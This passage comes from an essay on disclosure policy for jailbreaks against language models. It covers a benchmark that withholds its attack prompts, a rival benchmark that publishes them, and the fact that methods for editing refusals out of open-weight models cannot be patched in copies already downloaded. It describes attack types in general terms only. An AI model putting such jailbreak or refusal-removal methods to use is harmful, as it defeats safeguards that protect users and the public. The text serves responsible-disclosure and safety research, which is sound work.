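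Bounties and clearinghouses handle one jailbreak at a time. A benchmark tests many jailbreaks on several models and publishes a comparison. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks therefore need different disclosure rules. Readers need enough detail to trust the comparison, but publishing the prompts would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass the test.

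MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, tested known jailbreaks on eight open-weight models. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% with one. MLCommons published an overall grade for each model, the scoring rules and the error rates of the automated judges. It withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks, but auditors and trusted researchers can examine them under controlled conditions.

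Maple and colleagues treated every release decision as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm, not just the most likely one. They also withheld each model's scores on individual types of harm, such as weapons or child sexual exploitation, because their measurements were not yet accurate enough. Anyone who publishes a ranking could also withhold scores that are not accurate enough, since a wrong score can mislead customers even when it doesn't help attackers.

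JailbreakBench, another benchmark, instead requires people who submit attacks to release them, which makes results much easier to check. With MLCommons, outsiders have to rely on whoever gets access, and the reviewers of the attack code so far have included one of MLCommons' own member organizations. A developer also learns less from a grade than from a private report containing a working prompt, so a benchmark can supplement a reporting channel but not replace it.

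### Reports about open weights

None of these channels can deliver a fix to a model that people have already downloaded. Suppose a researcher discovers a cheaper way to edit refusals out of ten open-weight models and gives their developers 90 days before publishing it. After the 90 days, every existing copy is as vulnerable as before. The delay keeps the method from some attackers for three months and gives the developers time to test unreleased models. They may still have no good defense to add, in which case the report would be most useful for deciding whether to release the next model's weights at all.

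More can be done about a jailbreak that works through prompts, because a company that hosts an open-weight model or builds a product on it can filter the prompts even if the original developer can't change the copies. But the developer may not know who those companies are, so a private report to the developer alone might not reach most of the people able to act. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread through fine-tuned models as a problem for future versions of FLARE-AI to address. Hugging Face could contact people who have uploaded modified versions, but not everyone who has downloaded them.

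Researchers who work on downloaded models have the advantage of not needing an account that a company could close, though the model's license can still restrict them. MLCommons would have let a developer block publication if its license prohibited benchmarking, but none of the eight did. These researchers are less likely to be paid, because the bounties that accept jailbreaks cover attacks on the companies' own services, not new ways to edit open weights.

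A clearinghouse could also warn people who have no connection to the model. If a modified model can find and exploit flaws in a popular program, the program's maintainers can fix those flaws, even though nobody can fix the model.
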